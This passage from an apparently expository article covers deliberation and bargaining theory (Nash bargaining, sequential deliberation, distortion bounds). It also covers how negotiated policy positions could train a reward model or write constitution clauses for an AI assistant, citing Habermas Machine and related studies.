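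If the default lies between the two people's ideal positions, any move makes one of them worse off, so the default stands. Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* that the outcome in both cases is the median of the two ideal positions and the default. For Ruth and Daniel, the outcome is 2 if the default is 1, 3 if it is 3, and 5 if it is 5.

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. No other option would help one person without hurting the other. The two people count equally. The outcome doesn't depend on the units in which each person measures gains. It also stays the same if an option the pair would not have chosen is removed. A later result, which Fain and colleagues cite, gives the solution a more practical basis by showing that two people who take turns making offers, with some risk in each round that the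 talks collapse, also reach it if both play well.

*Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (Dharan, Guru and Sun, 2023) questions the last condition. Suppose one person ranks position 2 above 3 above 4, and the other ranks them in reverse. Position 3 looks like a fair compromise. If the organiser deletes position 4, position 3 becomes the second person's favourite, so that person gives up nothing by agreeing to it. Nash's condition still requires the pair to pick 3, but real people might not.

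Ruth and Daniel agreed on 3 with a default of 1, although the theory predicts 2. That prediction assumes that both see the same distances between positions, so they may not have bargained badly. Suppose a move from 2 to 3 is only 0.3 times as bad for Ruth as a move from 2 to 1, while Daniel counts all steps as equal. The product of their gains over the default is then 1 × 1 = 1 at position 2 and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 at position 3.

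### Handing each agreement to the next pair

Fain and colleagues use this bargain as the building block of *sequential deliberation*:

1. Take some person's ideal position as the first default.
2. Draw two people at random.
3. Let them bargain. If they agree, their joint position becomes the new default. If they don't, the old default stays.
4. Repeat with new pairs for a fixed number of rounds. The last outcome is the collective choice.

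Bargaining among everyone at once would not work. If a group includes someone at 1 and someone at 5, any move away from the default makes one of them worse off, so the group always keeps the default.

Fain and colleagues judge a collective choice by adding up its distances from everyone's ideal positions and dividing by the lowest total that any option could achieve. A procedure's *distortion* is the highest value this ratio can take for any set of ideal positions. If the procedure involves chance, the ratio uses the average total.

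Suppose ten people have ideal positions 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the process starts at 5.

| Round | Default | Ideal positions of the pair | Outcome | Total distance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 10 |

No option has a total below 10, so an organiser who stopped after the second round would get a ratio of 1.2. The process never comes to rest, since two people at 5 can always move it back up. But some outcomes are much more common than others. If *G* is the share of people whose ideal position is at or below a given option, then in the long run the outcome is at or below that option with probability

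$$\frac{G^2}{G^2+(1-G)^2}$$

as Tu and Goel (2026) show in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*. For these ten people, the outcome is 3 about 54% of the time, 4 about 25%, 2 about 14%, 5 about 6% and 1 about 1%. The average total distance is 11.7, a ratio of 1.17. If the organiser simply adopted the ideal position of a randomly chosen person, the average would be 14.

### Why the distortion stays low

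The proof treats each gap in the scale separately. Six of the ten people are below the gap between 3 and 4, and four are above it. The median of three positions is on the same side of the gap as at least two of them. A new pair therefore puts the outcome above the gap if both people are above it (probability 0.16), puts it below if both are below (0.36), and otherwise leaves it on the same side as before. In the long run, the outcome is above the gap 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 31% of the time.

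The best option is below the gap, which leaves four people on the wrong side. The process leaves an average of 4.6 on the wrong side, which is 1.15 times as many. If the smaller side holds a share *f* of the population, this ratio is

$$\frac{1-f}{f^2+(1-f)^2}$$

It reaches its maximum of (1 + √2)/2, about 1.207, when *f* is about 0.29. Since the total distance is the sum over all the gaps, the overall ratio can't exceed that maximum. Tu and Goel confirm that some populations reach it. If 71 people want position 1 and 29 want position 5, the outcome is position 5 about one time in seven.

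Fain and colleagues round the bound up to 1.208 and prove it for all *median graphs*. A median graph, such as a line, tree or grid, is a network of options in which, for any three options, exactly one option lies on a shortest route between each pair. Any median graph can be rewritten as a list of yes-or-no features, each of which behaves like one gap in a scale. After *t* rounds the distortion is at most 1.208 + 6/2^*t*, so it falls below 1.22 within nine rounds. Nine rounds need at most 20 people, however large the population is.

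They also worked out what more restricted procedures could achieve:

| Procedure | Options | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential deliberation, in the long run | Any median graph | At most about 1.208 |
| Choose an option on a shortest route between two people's ideal positions | Median graphs in general | At least 1.125 |
| Choose someone's ideal position or the median of three | Median graphs in general | At least 1.316 |
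| Choose someone's ideal position | Median graphs in general | At least 2 |
| Sequential deliberation | Any consistent set of distances | At most 3 |

The minimum distortion of 1.125 applies to every scheme in which two people find an option that neither could improve on for themselves without hurting the other. Sequential deliberation is one such scheme, so no redesign within that class would bring the distortion down to 1 on every median graph.

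The bound of 2 comes from a star-shaped network. Suppose 100 people each want a different rule, and another rule that is nobody's favourite is one step from each of them. The total distance from that rule to all 100 people is 100. Any person's favourite is two steps from each of the other 99 people, for a total of 198. The worst case of 3 is more contrived, because it requires every pair of people to have an option that they very slightly prefer to the best one and that everybody else dislikes. None of these bad cases fits on a single ordered scale.

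Fain and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy in sequential deliberation when people report their ideal positions to a platform, which computes the median of the two reports and the default. Suppose Ruth's ideal is 2, her partner's is 4 and the default is 5. The outcome is 4, and reporting 1 instead of 2 wouldn't lower it. She can change the outcome only by reporting a position above 4, which would move it further from her ideal. Lying doesn't help her over later rounds either, even if she might be drawn again, as long as everyone else reports honestly. A live conversation gives people other ways to mislead, such as pretending that they would rather have the default than accept a compromise.

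### The trouble with one default for every pair

In the protocol for Ruth and Daniel, pairs don't pass on their agreements, and every pair has the same default of 1. If people bargain as Nash's theory predicts, each pair settles on the lower of its two ideal positions, so the pooled results lean towards the default.

If the organiser draws random pairs from the ten people above with a default of 1, the joint positions are 1 in 19% of pairs, 2 in 32%, 3 in 33%, 4 in 12% and 5 in 4%, so the median is 2. With a default of 5, the median joint position is 4. The median ideal position is 3 under both defaults, so the organiser could move the collective result by two steps without changing anybody's views. Real pairs won't follow the theory exactly, but a median joint position means little unless the organiser has tried more than one default.

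Chains avoid this problem. A thousand pairs could form about 111 chains of nine, each starting from a different person's ideal position. In the long run, a chain ends at or below a given option more than half the time if and only if more than half of the population has an ideal position at or below it. The median of the chains' final outcomes should therefore be close to the population's median ideal position. But the pairs in a chain have to negotiate one after another, so nine 32-minute sessions take almost five hours. The theory also assumes that both people in a pair are drawn at random, whereas the protocol matches opponents.

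### Choosing between two options at a time

*Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2026) proposes a procedure without a default. For every two options on the list, the organiser matches as many people as possible who prefer one option with people who prefer the other. Each pair of people then supports the option with the smaller total distance from their two ideal positions. If the options are 1 and 5 and their ideal positions are 1 and 4, the totals are 0 + 3 = 3 for option 1 and 4 + 1 = 5 for option 5, so the person at 4, who has less at stake, gives way and the pair supports option 1.

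An ordinary vote would not record that difference. Suppose 50 people are at position 3 and lean slightly towards option 1 over option 5, while another 50 are at position 5. The vote is tied. If option 1 wins the tie-break, the total distance is 50 × 2 + 50 × 4 = 300, compared with 100 for option 5. If each person at position 3 is paired with someone at position 5, each pair's total distance is 6 for option 1 and 2 for option 5, so all 50 pairs choose option 5. If the organiser counts each pair's choice as one extra vote, option 5 wins by 100 to 50.

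With two options and equal weights, Munagala and colleagues show that the winner's total distance is at most

$$\frac{2}{s}-1$$

times the lowest possible, where *s* is the number of points the winner gets divided by the number of people. A simple majority without conversations guarantees only that *s* is at least 1/2, for a distortion of 3. With the pairs' choices included, the winner always has an *s* of at least 2/3, which brings the distortion down to 2.

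No fixed rule that uses only votes and pairs' choices can guarantee a total distance below twice the minimum. Suppose two people prefer option 1, one prefers option 5, and any matched pair supports option 5. The first two people might be at 1 and the third at 5, with the pair's tie between the options going to option 5. The total distances are then 4 for option 1 and 8 for option 5. But the first two might instead be at 3 and barely prefer option 1, making the totals 8 and 4. The organiser sees the same data in both cases, so whichever option the rule picks could have twice the total distance of the other.

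Five options make ten comparisons. The winner has to do well enough against each rival, either directly or through a third option that clearly beats the rival. With the right thresholds and weights, the distortion is 3. Without conversations, rules that use only comparisons between two options have a distortion of at least 3.11, but fixed rules that use everyone's full ranking already achieve 3. With more than two options, the benefit is mainly that each person has less to do. In a large enough population, each participant will probably have to make only one comparison and have one conversation.

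Careful matching matters. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) had every possible pair of people compare every two options, and a simple rule for choosing the winner gave a distortion of 4.414. Groups of three reduced it to 2.78, which is lower than any fixed rule can guarantee without deliberation. If each group instead names its favourite from the whole list, the distortion stays at 3 for any fixed group size, because each group may have a favourite that nobody else likes.

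These results depend on optimistic assumptions about conversation. Nash's theory lets each person refuse a loss and doesn't compare one person's steps with another's. The total-distance rule requires both people to put their feelings on a common scale and the one who cares less to give in, so someone who exaggerates how much they care would win more often. Munagala and colleagues also assume that talking doesn't change anyone's ideal position. They defend this by noting that deliberation in a small sample doesn't change the wider population's views. The assumption is reasonable for estimating what the population wants now, but it leaves out one of the main reasons for having people talk, which is that they may change their minds.

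### When people don't bargain ideally

Dharan and colleagues simulated sequential deliberation with imperfect bargainers. They placed 300 simulated people in three clusters on a line with 50 options and ran 1,000 ten-round simulations for each way of bargaining. Ideal bargainers had an average ratio of 1.16. In the selfish version, the more selfish person in each pair pulled the outcome towards their own ideal position, and the average rose to 1.24, which is above the long-run worst case for ideal bargainers. The selfish version also stopped improving after one round.

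The average pull was only about a tenth of the scale's length, or less than half a step on a five-option scale, so the procedure appears quite sensitive to unequal bargaining power. But the harm may be partly an artefact because, as Dharan and colleagues describe the rule, the size of the pull doesn't depend on how close the outcome already is to the selfish person's ideal position, so the pull can move the outcome past it. On the other hand, they assigned selfishness at random. If the more forceful people in a real population mostly wanted position 5, their influence would push every chain towards it.

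In an "unselfish" version, both people shifted their ideal positions towards each other and towards the default after bargaining. The average ratio was 1.17, almost the same as for ideal bargainers. Ten rounds involve at most 20 of the 300 people, so these shifts barely changed the population. The effect could be much larger in a project where every participant negotiates.

Tu and Goel study people who shift their positions towards the current default before they bargain. In their example, a professor drafts a rule for a laboratory and pairs of students revise it. Because large edits are awkward, the students ask for less than they want. If the default is 1 and everyone moves halfway towards it, Ruth argues for 1.5 and Daniel for 3, and the outcome is 1.5 instead of 2. The model allows any point on a line, but the five-option scale has no policy at 1.5, so a pair might move to 2 or stay at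 1.

This drift slows the process down. Without it, the expected distance between two chains with different starting points falls by at least half in each round. If people move halfway to the default, that distance is guaranteed to fall by only a quarter. After nine rounds, up to 7.5% of the initial distance can remain, compared with 0.2% without the drift. The results of short chains would then partly depend on where the organiser started them.

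In the long run, however, the drift never raises the average total distance and often lowers it, because the outcome no longer jumps to an extreme whenever two like-minded people meet. If ideal positions are spread evenly over a line, the long-run ratio is 1.14 without drift and between 1.04 and 1.06 with the halfway drift. Drift does not help in the worst cases. With 71 people at 1 and 29 at 5, the ratio is about 1.207 however strong the drift is. Tu and Goel assume that everybody drifts by the same proportion. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, so how far real negotiators would drift has yet to be measured.

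### Compared with a simple median

On a single ordered scale, the organiser can ask everyone for their ideal position and take the median. No option has a lower total distance, so the ratio is 1, compared with 1.17 for sequential deliberation among the ten people above. The median still minimises total distance if the steps are unequal, as long as everyone sees the same distances. Dharan and colleagues point out that it also gives people no reason to misreport when preferences are single-peaked. If the aim is to minimise total distance on a known scale, there is no reason to use pairs to combine people's positions.

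Pairs are more useful when nobody can list the options in advance. Fain and colleagues give the example of a university with millions of dollars to spend on its campus. Students might ask for a gym, a library or a student centre. Unlike a median, two students talking could produce a package that nobody had proposed, such as new gym equipment, a remodelled dining hall and money for scholarships.

The same applies to a written rule for an assistant. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a process in which simulated people start alone and form groups around compromise texts. A software mediator picks two groups and proposes a text between their positions, and each member votes on whether to join a new group around it. The process ends when one group contains a majority. In the simplest version, people accept any text closer to their ideal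 than the existing rule.

In their simulations, groups did reach texts that a majority supported. *Coalition Formation Demo*, an online version in which a language model writes the compromises, claims that everyone in the winning group "genuinely prefers" the result to the existing rule. But it infers those preferences from the similarity of sentence embeddings, and Blair and colleagues found that embeddings often reflect wording better than stance. Real people would have to confirm that they prefer the new text.

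Strength of feeling matters, as the tied vote between options 1 and 5 showed, and this is another reason to use pairs. A median treats someone who barely prefers 3 to 4 the same as someone who can't accept 4. A separate question about strength would take less effort than a conversation, although people can exaggerate in either.

Conversation may also change what people want. In that case, the organiser can take the median of the private positions people mark afterwards and compare it with the median from before. The paired discussions then help people form their views, and the median combines those views. This avoids the bias that a shared default creates in the joint positions, although the default may still have influenced the discussions.

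Minimising total distance is itself a debatable goal. With 71 people at position 1 and 29 at position 5, the median is 1 and the total distance is 116. Position 3 has a total of 200, a ratio of 1.72, which makes it a poor choice by this standard, but it may be the only position both groups could accept. To find out, the organiser can report, alongside the median, what share of people at each end of the scale have position 3 in their acceptance range and how often pairs from opposite ends agree on it under different defaults.

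## Training a reward model on negotiated positions

A median is enough to identify which of five policies a population wants, but developers need a reward model to score the answers an assistant writes. To train one, the organiser has to turn each negotiation into comparisons between options.

### What each record shows

Ruth's records support different comparisons, each under its own assumption:

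| Record | Comparisons for Ruth | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| First mark at 2 | 2 over 1, 3, 4 and 5 | She marked her favourite |
| Order of the scale | 3 over 4 and 5; 4 over 5 | Her preferences are single-peaked |
| Acceptance range of 1 to 3 | 3 over 1; 1 over 4 and 5 | She knew that the default was 1 |
| Joint position of 3 | 3 over 1 | She felt free to refuse |
| Second mark at 3 | 3 over 1, 2, 4 and 5 | She marked her new favourite |

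The first three rows cover all ten pairs of options, so they give Ruth's full initial ranking: 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Daniel marked the end of the scale, so if his preferences are single-peaked, his first mark alone gives his ranking: 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.

The joint position adds much less information. Suppose the pair had settled on 2, with a default of 1, and either person could freely refuse. This would show that each of them preferred 2 to 1, but not how either ranked 2 against 3, because Daniel may have accepted 2 only after Ruth refused to go further. If the organiser recorded 2 as preferred to every other option, Daniel's data would contain three false comparisons: 2 over 3, 2 over 4 and 2 over 5.

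An agreement is still a useful check on the acceptance range. If Ruth had said she would accept nothing above 2 and then agreed to 3, either her range would have been wrong or she would have changed her mind.

Offers in the transcript are harder to interpret. If Daniel proposes 4 and Ruth refuses, she may prefer the default to 4, or she may expect to get 3 by holding out. A remark such as "I could live with 3, but I'd rather it said nothing than gave a verdict" is more informative, because it shows that the speaker ranks 3 over 1 and 1 over 4. Somebody has to find such remarks and check that they were sincere.

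### Failed negotiations

When a negotiation fails, the default stays in force, but that doesn't show that either person preferred it. If Ruth and Daniel had failed to agree, the assistant would decline to discuss rent caps, an outcome both of them rank below 2 and 3, so it would be wrong to count their failure as two votes for declining.

Dropping failed pairs causes a different error. Suppose 70 of 100 pairs reach agreement, and 10 of the 140 people in those pairs would refuse position 3, compared with 40 of the 60 people in the failed pairs. In a dataset of only the successful pairs, 7% of people would refuse position 3, but the true share is 25%.

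The organiser should therefore keep the private marks and acceptance ranges of every pair, but shouldn't derive any comparison from the failure itself.

### First, later or joint positions

Ruth puts 2 above 3 in her first mark and 3 above 2 in her second. If the organiser pools the marks, those two comparisons cancel out and Ruth appears indifferent, even though she had a preference each time.

The choice of marks depends on what the reward model is meant to predict. First marks are better for predictions about ordinary users, who haven't heard an opponent, while second marks are better for predictions about people who have. A model trained on joint positions would also learn the default's influence.

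Nobody appears to have trained reward models on all three and compared them. Developers could sensibly train one model on both sets of private marks, labeling each mark as made before or after the conversation, and then ask for either prediction. They can use the marks from a month later to test which earlier set better predicts what people go on to want. They can use the joint positions to check separately whether the model correctly predicts which options opponents accept.

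### From marks to scores

An *ordered logit* model predicts which position a person will mark. It gives each person a leaning $\eta$ and places four cut points, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_4$, between the five positions:

$$P(\text{mark} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau_k-\eta)}}$$

Suppose the cut points are −2, 0, 1 and 3 and Ruth's leaning is −1. She then has a 27% chance of marking position 1, 46% for position 2, 15% for 3, 10% for 4 and 2% for 5. The cut points can be unevenly spaced, so the positions don't have to be equal steps apart. Developers fit the model by choosing the leanings and cut points that make the recorded marks most probable. A language model could estimate each leaning from the reasons the person wrote.

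But an ordered logit predicts only marks. A 15% chance that Ruth marks 3 doesn't show how much she would mind getting 3. The Bradley–Terry model is better for that, because it learns from comparisons between options. For each comparison *i*, let $r_i^+$ be the score of the option the person preferred and $r_i^-$ the score of the other. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i w_i \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i^+-r_i^-)}}$$

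The weights $w_i$ make each person count equally, however many comparisons they supply. Ruth supplies ten, while someone who gave only a first mark, and whose preferences may not be single-peaked, supplies four. Without weights, Ruth would count two and a half times as much as the other person. Weighting each of her comparisons by 1/10 and each of the other person's by 1/4 gives both a total weight of 1.

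Choices between policies seem to carry information about individuals. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* used choices that volunteers made between randomly paired proposals from the two main candidates' programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a baseline in which everyone backs their own side's proposals. However, the volunteers chose alone, without negotiating.

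The reward model also has to score answers rather than position numbers, so the organiser can write several sample answers for each position and apply Ruth's ranking to them. The samples need to be similar in length and quality across positions. If the answers at position 3 are always longer or better written, the model may learn to reward length or polish.

### Combining two people's scores

Suppose a reward model predicts how much Ruth and Daniel would like each option, on a scale from 0 to 100, from their first marks and ranges. A *social welfare function* turns their separate scores into one group score. Three common choices are the average, the product and the minimum:

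| Option | Ruth | Daniel | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, facts only | 60 | 50 | 55 | 3,000 | **50** |
| 3, each side's arguments | 45 | 75 | 60 | **3,375** | 45 |
| 4, also which are stronger | 30 | 95 | **62.5** | 2,850 | 30 |

Each rule selects a different option. The average selects option 4 because Daniel gains more from it than Ruth loses. The minimum depends only on the less satisfied person and selects option 2. The product falls between them and selects option 3.

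All three belong to one family, in which $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rule dislikes inequality:

$$W_\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $u_i$ is person *i*'s score. The formula gives the average at $\alpha=0$ and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. It is undefined at $\alpha=1$, where the *n*th root of the product of the scores replaces it.

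These rules need more information than comparisons provide. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between one person's scores, so Ruth's scores would fit her choices equally well if 30 were added to all of them. After that change, the average would still pick 4, but the minimum would now pick 3, and the product would pick 4.

The organiser could fix the zero point by measuring each person's gain over the default. If declining scores 35 for Ruth and 20 for Daniel, Ruth would refuse position 4, and the products of their gains are 25 × 30 = 750 for position 2 and 10 × 55 = 550 for position 3. The product rule then picks position 2, as Nash's theory does, but the result again depends on the default.

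Using the minimum is also risky in a large population, because the lowest of thousands of predicted scores for an option may well come from a prediction error, and that one error could decide the result.

### A reward model for group agreement

The closest human systems worked with groups rather than pairs. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one, a model trained to write statements that a small group would endorse. The study involved 3,211 people in Britain, divided into 746 groups, and cost about £46,000.

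Members of each group separately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted candidate statements from these opinions, and the members rated the statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. The researchers turned each person's six agreement ratings into up to 15 comparisons, dropping ties and excluding people whose repeated ratings were unreliable. They trained a reward model on these comparisons with the standard loss for comparisons. The model took the question, one person's opinion and a statement as input and predicted how strongly that person would agree. To choose a statement for a group, the system drafted 16 candidates, scored each one for every member, and picked the one with the best group score.

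In more than 70% of comparisons, groups preferred the resulting statements to those from models given only instructions or examples. Participants preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion written by another group member about 65% of the time, though those opinions were easier to beat because they were not attempts at consensus. When a question had split the group, everyone agreed with at least one of the system's statements in 41% of cases.

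A version that used the first draft without scoring it with the reward model did only slightly worse, though the difference was statistically significant. People whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out agreed with the statements 0.47 points less, which shows that the statements depended on the group's opinions.

Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the average, the product and the minimum, but the choice of rule may still matter for a policy scale. A paragraph can include one point for each member, so the same text may do well under every rule. On the five-step scale, moving towards Daniel usually means moving away from Ruth, so the rules can favour different positions. The researchers also assumed that one person's scores are comparable with another's, and any error in that assumption could hide real differences between the rules.

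### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this approach into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their experiments had 5,734 British participants, usually in groups of five. Groups moved from private opinions to drafts, criticism and revised statements without their members ever speaking to one another.

The system still predicts each person's preferences with a reward model, but it combines them through a simulated election instead of a welfare function. The election uses only each person's ranking of the candidate statements, so adding 30 to all of Ruth's scores would not change the result. The voting rule also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. However, the election ignores how strongly people prefer one statement to another. Ruth ranks the three options 2, 3, 4 and Daniel ranks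 them 4, 3, 2, so they tie on every pair of options, and only other people's votes could break the ties.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were members of the public, not professionals. They had some training and were promised a bonus, but their statements didn't go through a round of criticism.

Positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, which is 20 points for a three-to-two split and 100 for a unanimous group. The gap rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups, unanimity rose from 23% to 39%. It didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other opinions wasn't enough. But those people didn't talk to each other either, so this control doesn't show what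 would happen if Ruth and Daniel had a conversation.

Participants could also agree with a statement without changing their view. They reported no change in their own view in 60% of rounds, but in 67% they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. This may be because a broad statement can include a view that hasn't changed.

The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, roughly in proportion to the minority's size. After criticism, that weight rose to 36%. But people's own positions shifted towards the initial majority more often than towards the minority. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar gains in agreement.

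### What critics and later projects add

Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* that participants may have trusted the AI mediator because it seemed objective, without understanding design choices such as how it ranks statements. If so, part of the measured agreement reflects trust in the mediator's apparent neutrality.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two further objections. Volpe argues that Habermas, the philosopher after whom the system is named, did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training target, the data and the method of combining preferences all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. In the table above, for example, the choice between the average and the minimum determines whether the assistant takes position 4 or position 2.

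In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh object to weighting every vote equally. A tenant facing eviction presumably has more at stake in rent caps than a homeowner does. It is less clear who has more at stake in how an assistant discusses the issue, and giving more weight to votes from people with high stakes would again reward exaggeration.

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation may lose some of what people gain by meeting. Two-person negotiation keeps more of that benefit but requires both people to be available at the same time.

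*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that developers could instruct the Habermas Machine to bring out disagreement instead of consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) hands deliberation to AI representatives because people would otherwise have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. This is risky for an organiser collecting preferences, because the representatives' predictions would replace the human data. The original Habermas Machine questions and data are public, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), so developers could test a reward model on them before paying for new negotiations.

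### Training on negotiations between models

Two projects from 2026 trained models on two-party conflicts that involved no human negotiators.

In *Learning to Negotiate*, two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model negotiated over generated dilemmas. The researchers gave them opposing roles from a list of 25 pairs, such as cutting costs against raising quality. After each turn, another model judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, it scored their final text from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a broad goal that includes knowledge, benevolence and the power to act. If they hadn't agreed within seven turns, the score was 0.

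The training method compares eight negotiations of the same dilemma. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose seven negotiations score 4 and one fails, scoring 0. The average is 3.5, so each success gets about +0.38 and the failure gets about −2.65. Training therefore discourages the failure seven times as strongly as it encourages each success.

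During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. A separate model judged the trained model's solutions better at resolving the conflict than the original model's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on how the models generated text. The researchers did not ask people whether the solutions were acceptable, and they warn that faster agreement could mean premature compromise.

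Scoring failure as zero measures preferences poorly, though it may suit a model that has to learn to find solutions. With Ruth's scores above, an agreement on position 4 would leave her worse off than the default, yet this method would score it higher than an honest failure to agree.

In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write compromises for 2,400 pairs of opposing human opinions about whether public places felt safe or welcoming. In their best method, a separate model measured how closely each draft matched the two views in empathy, and Claude revised its drafts using those scores.

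Fifty people then rated compromises, each from a viewpoint the researchers had assigned. The best method's two compromises were the first choice 37% and 40% of the time, compared with 18% for one written with step-by-step reasoning alone and 5% for one written from a single instruction. This is evidence that feedback helped, but the raters were imagining another person's reaction.

The researchers also trained two smaller models to assign higher probability to the good compromises and lower probability to weaker ones. One model's score for word overlap with the good compromises rose from 0.16 to 0.32, compared with 0.26 after ordinary fine-tuning. This score doesn't measure whether anyone would accept the new texts.

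### Do model pairs behave like human pairs?

If they did, an organiser could simulate thousands of negotiations cheaply. The best test comes from KODIS, the collection of role-played disputes over a jersey. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* compared 248 human conversations from KODIS with 250 simulated by each of four models. The researchers gave the models personality profiles and priorities that matched the human distribution.

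| Pairs | Walked away | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 |

With simulated pairs, the choice of model could therefore make the same dispute look easy or almost impossible to settle. GPT-4.1 came closest to people in how anger rose and fell, and Claude came closest in its mix of tactics, even though it never walked away. All four models expressed more anger than the human pairs.

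Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, found that no personality trait significantly predicted how well a human did in the dispute, but in all three models tested, the more agreeable negotiator got a worse deal. A simulated dataset could therefore favour whatever the less agreeable characters wanted. Kwon and colleagues doubt that models with assigned personalities can reliably stand in for people.

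Newer models have replaced all of these, and they may behave more like people or less. The human participants were also playing a role, and none had actually lost money on a jersey. Simulated pairs are useful for finding faults in the software and scoring before a study begins, but the organiser would have to check any new model against human negotiations before using its results as preference data.

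### When agreement itself earns the reward

A reward for agreement can favour vague text. Suppose someone proposes a sixth position: "The assistant should discuss contested issues fairly and with care." Ruth and Daniel might each give it 70. Its average is 70, its product 4,900 and its minimum 70, so it beats positions 2, 3 and 4 on all three measures. But it doesn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether the assistant may say which arguments are stronger. Changing the welfare function can't solve this problem, because it comes from what the two people were scoring.

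The same can happen in the assistant's answers. Suppose a user asks about rent caps, and the assistant replies that people hold strong views on both sides and that much depends on local conditions. Neither Ruth nor Daniel would object strongly, so a reward model trained to predict objections might score the reply well, even though it teaches the user nothing about the arguments.

Some measures of balance have a similar weakness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues selected compromises by how close their similarity scores for the two views were. Taken alone, this measure favours a text that scores 0.1 for both views over one that scores 0.8 and 0.7, even though the first barely reflects either view.

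A response that evades a dilemma can also look like a solution. One dilemma in *Learning to Negotiate* concerns a therapist whose client admits to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. The trained model recommended guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, and the judging model praised this as a realistic synthesis. But the plan works only if the client agrees to confess, so it doesn't address the conflict between confidentiality and justice where it is hardest, when the client refuses.

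There is little direct evidence on how often rewards for agreement produce vague text. In Dong and colleagues' analysis of Habermas Machine statements, vagueness somewhat reduced strong agreement but hardly raised disagreement. A rule that counts only objections would therefore do little to discourage it.

The fixed policy scale offers some protection against agreement on empty rules, because people have to choose between specific ones. Developers can extend that protection to the assistant's answers by having people identify each sample answer's position on the scale before anyone scores it for agreement. If readers can't tell whether an answer follows position 2, 3 or 4, the developers should rewrite it or leave it out of the training data.

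## Writing a constitution from negotiated positions

Besides training a reward model, developers can write an agreement as a clause in a constitution and train the assistant to follow it. People can read the clause, unlike the numbers in which a reward model stores what it has learned from Ruth and Daniel. Unlike a mark on the scale, a clause can also include a condition.

Suppose the default is position 3. Ruth refuses 5 and Daniel refuses 2, since each prefers the default, so if they can only choose a number, they stay at 3. But Ruth's concern is elections, while Daniel wants people who ask for a judgment to get one. They therefore agree that the assistant should give only facts while an issue is on the ballot. At other times, it should give each side's arguments and say which are stronger if the user asks. They had nothing to trade when choosing a single position, but adding a condition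 splits one policy into several, so each of them can concede on the parts that matter less to them.

### From agreements to a clause

The organiser first collects every pair's joint position, any condition attached to it, and the reasons each person wrote separately. Suppose 200 pairs of opponents negotiate with a default of 3, and 80 keep position 3 for every case, 70 agree on some version of the election condition, 20 agree on other conditions and 30 fail to agree. The 80 are weaker evidence for position 3 than they seem, because a pair that found nothing better than the default would also end there.

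The next step is to group the agreements by what the assistant would do. "Facts only near an election" and "no opinions while people are voting" belong together if they rule out the same answers. Software can propose the groups, but people should check them, since embeddings can put opposite stances together when the wording is similar. The reasons should be listed separately, because people who agree on a condition may disagree about other cases. For example, one person may want the election condition because they fear manipulation, and another because they think companies should stay out of politics.

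The organiser then drafts a clause for each large group, staying close to the participants' words: "While an issue is on the ballot, give facts only. At other times, give each side's arguments, and say which are stronger if the user asks." Readers should be able to trace a clause to the evidence for it. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, scored how well the evidence supported each draft clause. A model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly a participant's statement supported the clause. They multiplied that rating by the statement's approval in the demographic group that liked it least, so a rating of 0.8 and approval of 60% gave a score of 0.48.

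Next, people who did not write the clause apply it to concrete cases. A tenant asks about rent caps in a city that votes on one next month. A student abroad asks about the same vote. A third user asks about rent caps in a city where a candidate for mayor has promised one. Readers will probably agree about the tenant and disagree about the other two. A redraft could say "in the month before a public vote on the issue itself, wherever the user is", which would cover the student but not the candidate's promise. That promise may be what Ruth was worried about, so the pairs need to see the redraft.

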